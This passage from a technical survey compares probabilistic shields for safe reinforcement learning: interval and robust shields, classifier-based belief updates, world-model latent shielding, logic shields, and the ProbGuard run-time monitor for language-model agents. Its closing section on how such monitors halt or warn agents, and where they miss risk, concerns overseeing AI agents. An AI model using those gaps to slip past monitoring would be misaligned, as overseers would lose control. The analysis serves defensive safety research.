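The better choice depends on how bad a failure is compared with getting stuck. Suppose a safe finish has a penalty of 0, a stuck run 1 and a failure c. Over 100 TaxiNet runs, the total penalty is 25.5c + 21.5 for the interval shield and 36c + 1 for the single-belief shield at β = 0.90, so the interval shield is better if c is above about 2. But if c is above about 3.1, the interval shield is worse than never setting off, which has a total penalty of 100. Leaving the taxiway is surely more than three times as bad as stopping to call for help, so by this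 measure none of the five shields makes the camera good enough for a run of 20 steps. Scarbro and Mangal reach a similar view, noting that a shield cannot recover information that the sensor never supplied.

They also compared their shields with the conformal shield, using the simulated camera from the 2025 paper. With a coverage of 0.995, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, while the interval shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. With a coverage of 0.95, the conformal shield never got stuck but failed in 75% of runs. It therefore finished at most 25% of runs safely, compared with 38% for the single-belief shield. Scarbro and Mangal say the conformal shield got stuck so often because it uses only the latest image, without the history or the state probabilities. The comparison assumes that the coverage guarantee holds, so it does not measure how the shield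 affects its own calibration.

The interval shield's main limit is computing time. On TaxiNet, each decision took 83 milliseconds, compared with 9.4 microseconds for the single-belief shield. The method was too slow for CartPole, which has 82 states, and Refuel, which has 344. Tracking a sample of beliefs is faster, at 21 milliseconds on TaxiNet, but the sample can miss the worst case, so the guarantee no longer applies.

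The simplified set also makes the interval shield stricter than necessary. On TaxiNet, its worst-case probability for an action was on average about 0.05 lower than the worst case in a sample of beliefs. At β = 0.95, the whole tolerance is 0.05, so the shield may block actions that are almost certainly safe. But some of the difference may be justified, because the sample can miss the true worst case.

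### Unknown transition probabilities

The interval shield assumes that the transition probabilities are known exactly. Several papers from 2026 instead assume that the agent sees its state, but that the designer knows only which transitions are possible and has to estimate their probabilities.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a fixed log of past behaviour. If the log contains N attempts at an action in a state, a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality gives each estimated probability a margin of

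√(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

where δ is the chance that this one interval is wrong. With δ = 0.001, a thousand attempts give a margin of 0.062. A margin of 0.01 takes about 38,000 attempts at every action in every state.

For each action, the shield computes the probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, assuming the worst transition probabilities within the intervals and the best later actions. It allows the action if this probability is above 1 − λ. With confidence 1 − α, every allowed action then also meets this threshold in the real system. This guarantee holds only if every state has such an action. In a state without one, the shield allows the actions that come closest to the threshold.

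Galesloot and colleagues used the shield with learning methods that try to improve on an existing policy without new data. With small logs, the shielded methods earned more reward on average than the unshielded ones. In a Pacman maze with 118,000 states, the worst ten of 1,000 shielded runs had a higher average reward than the unshielded runs as a whole. With large logs, shielded and unshielded methods did about equally well. The experiments measured safety only indirectly, through the negative reward for entering an unsafe state. In the experiments in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shields based on intervals guaranteed the required safety but were conservative when data were scarce, whereas shields based on the most likely probabilities did not guarantee it.

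Without a log, the agent has to learn the probabilities while it is running. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes as more data arrive. A cautious shield can block the actions that would provide the data needed to improve it. Suppose the risk of an action is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield is computed using the 30% figure and blocks the action, so the agent never collects the data that could show the real risk is 12%. An optimistic shield uses 10% and allows the action. Brorholt and colleagues mostly use the robust version, but on 5% of steps the agent ignores the shield and picks an action at random. This provides data about blocked actions, but the shield doesn't fully protect the agent during training.

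The results varied between the five test environments. In one, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well. The final policy ended in an unsafe state in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and 3.9% with the adaptive shield. In an aircraft task with a limit of 5%, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. The shield seldom found an action within that limit, so it mostly chose the safest ones available. The robust version can also keep an agent on the first tolerable route it finds, because a less familiar route has wider intervals and so looks more dangerous, even if it is safer.

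All three papers assume the agent sees its state. Combining their intervals with those for the sensor would add another product of unknown quantities to the belief update, which is already too slow for models with 82 states. The data would also be harder to collect, because an agent that can't see its state can't count how often one state follows another.

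## Can the belief come from a learned model?

Even the interval shield requires a list of states, exact transition probabilities and a small set of sensor outputs. An agent with a camera almost never gets the same image twice, and nobody has a complete list of states for a video game or a kitchen. Researchers have therefore replaced parts of the hand-written model with neural networks, whose errors the earlier guarantees don't cover.

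### A classifier in the belief update

Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, keep the states and transition probabilities and replace only the observation probabilities for images. In their example, a car should cross a junction only if the light is green and no ambulance is coming. It listens for sirens with an audio sensor whose error rates are known, and it sees the light through a camera. The usual belief update needs the probability of this exact image given a green light, which nobody can write down. An image classifier estimates the reverse, f(s | image), the probability of each state given the image. Bayes' rule connects the two:

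Z(image | s) = f(s | image) · Pr(image) / Pr(s)

Pr(image) is the same for every state, so it cancels when the belief is normalised. Schäfers and colleagues assume that Pr(s) is also the same for every state, so it cancels too. The new belief is then

b′(s′) = f(s′ | image) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / N

where N makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the ordinary update with the classifier's output in place of Z.

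The paper proves that the update is exact if the classifier's probabilities are exact. The proof also relies on the assumption about Pr(s), which training data can easily violate. Suppose a network classifies photographs of the door, and 80% of its training photographs show a clear door. For a photograph that looks clear, a perfectly calibrated network outputs 0.973, which already takes the 80% into account. Multiplying this by the agent's initial belief of 0.8 and normalizing counts the 80% twice and gives b(clear) = 0.993. A shield with β = 0.98 would then let the agent go after one photograph, although the correct belief is 0.973. If the network had trained on equal numbers of clear and blocked doors, it would output 0.9, and the update would give the correct belief of 0.973.

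Schäfers and colleagues tested the update with a standard POMDP planner on the junction, a frozen lake and a 5 × 5 grid in which each cell shows photographs of a different kind of flower. The table gives the average discounted reward.

| Task | Belief update with classifier | Latest image only | No images | Perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | −3.57 | −3.41 | −15.4 | −3.32 |
| Flower grid | 56.6 | 45.1 | 24.3 | 57.8 |
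| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Frozen lake, 8 × 8 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

Remembering earlier images helped most on the flower grid, where the classifier was least accurate. These tests measured reward, and none of them used a shield or checked a safety formula.

In further tests, some images had enough noise to reduce the classifier's accuracy to about 40%. The paper has two remedies for unreliable outputs. One ignores the classifier when an uncertainty score is too high, so that only the transition probabilities and other sensors change the belief. The other mixes the classifier's output with a uniform distribution. Neither helps when the classifier gives a wrong answer with high confidence, which was common for noisy images at the junction. Such errors are especially dangerous for a shield because they can push the belief above β when the action is unsafe.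 On the flower grid, ignoring uncertain outputs made the results worse, probably because the classifier could still narrow the choice to a few flowers.

If the classifier rules out every state that the agent considers possible, the update would divide by zero, so the method resets the belief to uniform. This reset would be risky in a shield, because a uniform belief can satisfy the safety cap even though the agent no longer knows where it is. For example, on a grid of 100 cells with four pits, a uniform belief gives b(U) = 0.04, which satisfies a cap of 0.05.

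The method does not bound the difference between the computed belief and the true one. Scarbro and Mangal can bound it because they treat the network's output as the observation and measure how often each output occurs in each state.

### Imagining the future

Unlike a classifier, a world model does not need a list of states to choose from. It is a neural network that learns from experience to predict the results of actions. He, León and Belardinelli (2021) use one in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* for what they call latent shielding. Their agent is based on Dreamer, which compresses its past images and actions into a set of numbers, the latent state. Dreamer learns to predict the next latent state before it receives the next image. He and colleagues add an output that predicts whether a latent state violates the safety formula, and train it on violations reported by the environment.

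When the agent proposes an action, the shield samples N possible futures of H steps from the world model. Each begins with the proposed action and continues with the agent's own policy, plus a little noise. If the share of futures with a violation is above a threshold, the shield looks for another action. If it finds none that passes, the agent acts at random.

He et al. used 20 two-step futures in a grid world that the agent sees as images. The table compares the number of violations with and without the shield.

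| Grid | Training, no shield | Training, shield | Per test episode, no shield | Per test episode, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2,306 | 1,262 | 2.25 | 0.30 |
| Randomly generated | 15,309 | 14,018 | 33.7 | 4.50 |

A shield that looked ahead in the simulator had no violations. With a learned model, the agent has to enter unsafe states to learn what they look like. He et al. leave the shield off at first, because an untrained model might label everything unsafe and stop the agent from exploring. They acknowledge that the method loses the formal guarantees of earlier shields.

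Twenty futures are also too few for a reliable estimate. With a threshold of 0.15, the shield allows an action if at most three of the 20 futures contain a violation. Even with a perfect world model, an action with a risk of 0.3 would pass about 11% of the time.

### How many futures are enough?

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive the number of futures needed to check the formula

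P≥1−Δ [always within n steps, safe]

Here "safe" is a state predicate, such as "not hit and not out of oxygen" in a submarine game, and the probability is for the agent's current policy. Suppose the shield could sample m futures from the true dynamics. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of safe futures is within ε of the true probability, with confidence 1 − δ, if

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The shield allows the action only if the share is at least 1 − Δ + ε, so the formula still holds if the estimate is too high by ε.

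The experiments used Δ = 0.1, ε = 0.09, n = 30 and m = 512. At least 99% of the futures must therefore be safe, which allows at most five unsafe ones. If the samples came from the true dynamics, δ would be 0.0005.

But the samples come from the world model, and the paper's bound for this case is four times as many futures, m ≥ 2 ln(2/δ) / ε². With 512 futures, δ rises to 0.25, so each check has a guaranteed confidence of only 75%. The shield would need 911 futures to reach 95%.

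The bound also assumes that the world model is accurate. From every state, the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state must be at most ε/n, or 0.003 in the experiments. If this distance has its usual definition, the largest difference in the probability of any event, the limit should be ε/(2n), because n errors of ε/n could add up to ε and leave no room for sampling error.

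Sampling more futures from a learned model does not reduce the model's error. If the model has never learned that enemies can enter from the left, even a million imagined futures will not show an enemy doing so. The method does not measure this error. For agents that see their state, Goodall and Belardinelli give a bound on the data needed to keep it small. Under this bound, on a grid with four actions and four possible next cells, an error of at most 0.003 with 95% confidence would take over 11 million attempts at every action in each cell. The bound is loose, but the experiments used only 10 million steps in total for each game.

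The sampling bound does not cover two other possible failures. The world model predicts only 15 steps ahead, and a separate network estimates the cost of violations after that, with some error. When the shield blocks an action, a backup policy trained to avoid violations chooses another, which the shield does not check.

### Is the latent state a belief?

The latent state is a compressed record of the agent's history. Goodall and Belardinelli call it a "belief state", but note that it is not a distribution over possible states. Ideally, the latent state keeps everything in the history that helps predict the hidden state. The paper proves that when it does, the error in predicting the next hidden state is no larger than the error in predicting the next latent state. Dreamer is trained to reduce the second error, but this doesn't show that either error is below 0.003.

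A good latent state could still be enough to check a PCTL formula. At the door, after one "clear" reading, about 2.7% of the imagined futures in which the agent goes through should end in a crash. The shield can estimate this share even though no number in the latent state represents b(blocked). With the settings from the experiments, it would almost always block the agent, because 97.3% is below the required 99%, although the formula would allow a risk of 10%. But the agent cannot read b(U) or the entropy from the latent state, so it would need another network to estimate these values before it could check the belief predicates of iLTL or DTL.

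The shield reduced violations in five Atari games, where the agent sees only the screen. Each result comes from a single training run.

| Game | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 33% |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 92% |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 21% |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97% |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 45% |

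In Seaquest, the submarine game, the best score rose from 4,860 to 145,550, probably because staying alive also earns points. In Enduro, an older learning algorithm with no shield had only 108,000 violations, so the choice of learner can matter more than the shield.

### Checking the backup policy

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) changes the shield to estimate the risk of taking the proposed action and then following the backup policy, so an allowed action leaves the agent with a backup whose risk the shield has estimated. Each step t has its own risk limit εₜ, and the limits add up to at most ε, the tolerated risk for the whole run.

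The paper states that the total risk is then at most ε if the backup policy's initial risk is below ε. But the agent can incur this initial risk and then also the risk that the shield allows in later steps. Suppose the limit for the whole run, ε, is 0.05, and the first move has an unavoidable crash risk of 0.049. The shield rejects the move, but the backup policy has to make it anyway. If the agent survives, the shield can still allow later actions with a combined risk of almost 0.05, so the total can approach 0.1. The sum of the initial risk and the step limits must therefore be at most ε.

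For agents that see their state, RECREG can learn the transition probabilities from counts. Its guarantee then depends on how often the agent has tried each action in each state, as with the logs that Galesloot and colleagues use. For agents that see images, RECREG relies on Dreamer's world model, and its guarantee again assumes that the model is accurate.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested this version on Seaquest with two formulas. One required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG earned more reward than the 2023 shield on both formulas and kept the violation rate low. For the other formula, which largely described good play, an agent without a shield also had few violations.

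### Reweighting actions

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) use neither a belief nor a model of the whole environment. They object that tracking a belief requires an environment model, a stronger assumption than their method needs. The designer writes a short program of safety rules, and neural networks supply facts about the current scene, each with a probability.

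In their example, a car has an obstacle in front with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Instead of blocking it, the shield changes the probability π(a) with which the policy chooses each action:

π⁺(a) = π(a) · Pr(safe | a) / Σ π(a′) · Pr(safe | a′)

where the sum covers all actions a′. Suppose the policy accelerates with probability 0.5 and its other actions are certain to be safe. The shield reduces the probability of accelerating to 0.14 / 0.64, or 0.22, and the crash risk from 0.36 to 0.16.

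Yang and colleagues prove that, according to the safety program, the new policy is always at least as safe as the old one. But the formula does not limit the remaining risk. If the policy always accelerates, the shield changes nothing, because it has no other action to shift probability to. To make the policy itself safer, Yang and colleagues add a penalty to its training that grows as its probability of being safe falls. The penalty covers every action, so the agent can learn that an action is dangerous without trying it.

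They compared their method with an unshielded learner and a shield that rounds every fact to true or false, using two grid games and a racing game. With sensors that were over 99% accurate, the reweighting method had 51% fewer violations and 4.5% higher rewards than the unshielded learner, and 25% fewer violations and 6.5% higher rewards than the rounding shield. In the racing game, the rounding shield caused 18% more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors. The sensors didn't capture the car's momentum, so an action could pass the shield's check and still take the car off the track.

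A longer lookahead makes the method safer but soon makes it much slower. In a Pacman game, looking two steps ahead instead of one reduced the normalised number of violations from 0.82 to 0.65, and three steps reduced it to 0.57. One evaluation took 0.01 seconds with one step, 0.66 seconds with three and 27 seconds with four.

Without a belief, the shield also can't combine readings over time, so the agent at the door could keep looking until the sensor made a mistake, as it could with the conformal shield.

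### Language-model agents

An agent based on a large language model chooses its next step by generating text, so it has no hand-written policy or transition table. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first called Pro2Guard, learns a model of the agent's behaviour from recorded runs. Each state in the model is a combination of answers to a few yes-or-no questions. For a household robot, these could be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away for ten minutes.

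ProbGuard counts how often one state follows another. In one example, a robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of those cases, which gives a probability of 0.168. The result is a Markov chain, which has no separate actions because the counts already include the agent's choices. At run time, the model checker PRISM computes the probability of "always not unsafe" from the current state. If this probability is below a threshold θ, ProbGuard either halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

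ProbGuard does not use a belief in the sense used here, because its chain gives probabilities for what happens next but it treats the current state as known. Suppose the robot's camera shows the stove as off, but there is a 20% chance that it is on. If the probability of staying safe is 0.98 with the stove off and 0.5 with it on, the probability of staying safe given the robot's belief is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.884. With θ = 0.9, a monitor that used the belief would intervene, but ProbGuard would use 0.98 and do nothing.

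Other run-time checks for these agents also appear to lack such a belief, based on Wang, Poskitt and colleagues' descriptions. AgentSpec and GuardAgent compare actions with fixed rules. ShieldAgent adds probabilities, but they concern how relevant each rule is, not which hidden state the agent is in.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They learned each chain from 30 runs.

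| Intervention | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| halt | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| halt | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| halt | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Halting at θ = 0.9 prevented most unsafe runs, but the robot completed only about one task in ten. Warnings kept the robot far more useful, although one run in seven was still unsafe.

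They also tested the monitor on a driving system that does not use a language model. With θ = 0.3, it raised no alarms on safe runs, and its average warning time before a violation ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across seven scenarios. With θ = 0.7, the longest average warning time was 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run, so an alarm at that setting is weak evidence of a coming violation.

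Thirty runs are far fewer than the method's guarantee requires. Estimating the probability of staying safe to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household chains. Even then, the guarantee holds only if the chosen conditions capture everything relevant about the past. For example, if the robot behaves differently after an earlier warning and no condition records that warning, the chain averages over both cases and can underestimate the risk in one of them. Changing the language model would also require new recordings, because the chain describes how one agent behaves.
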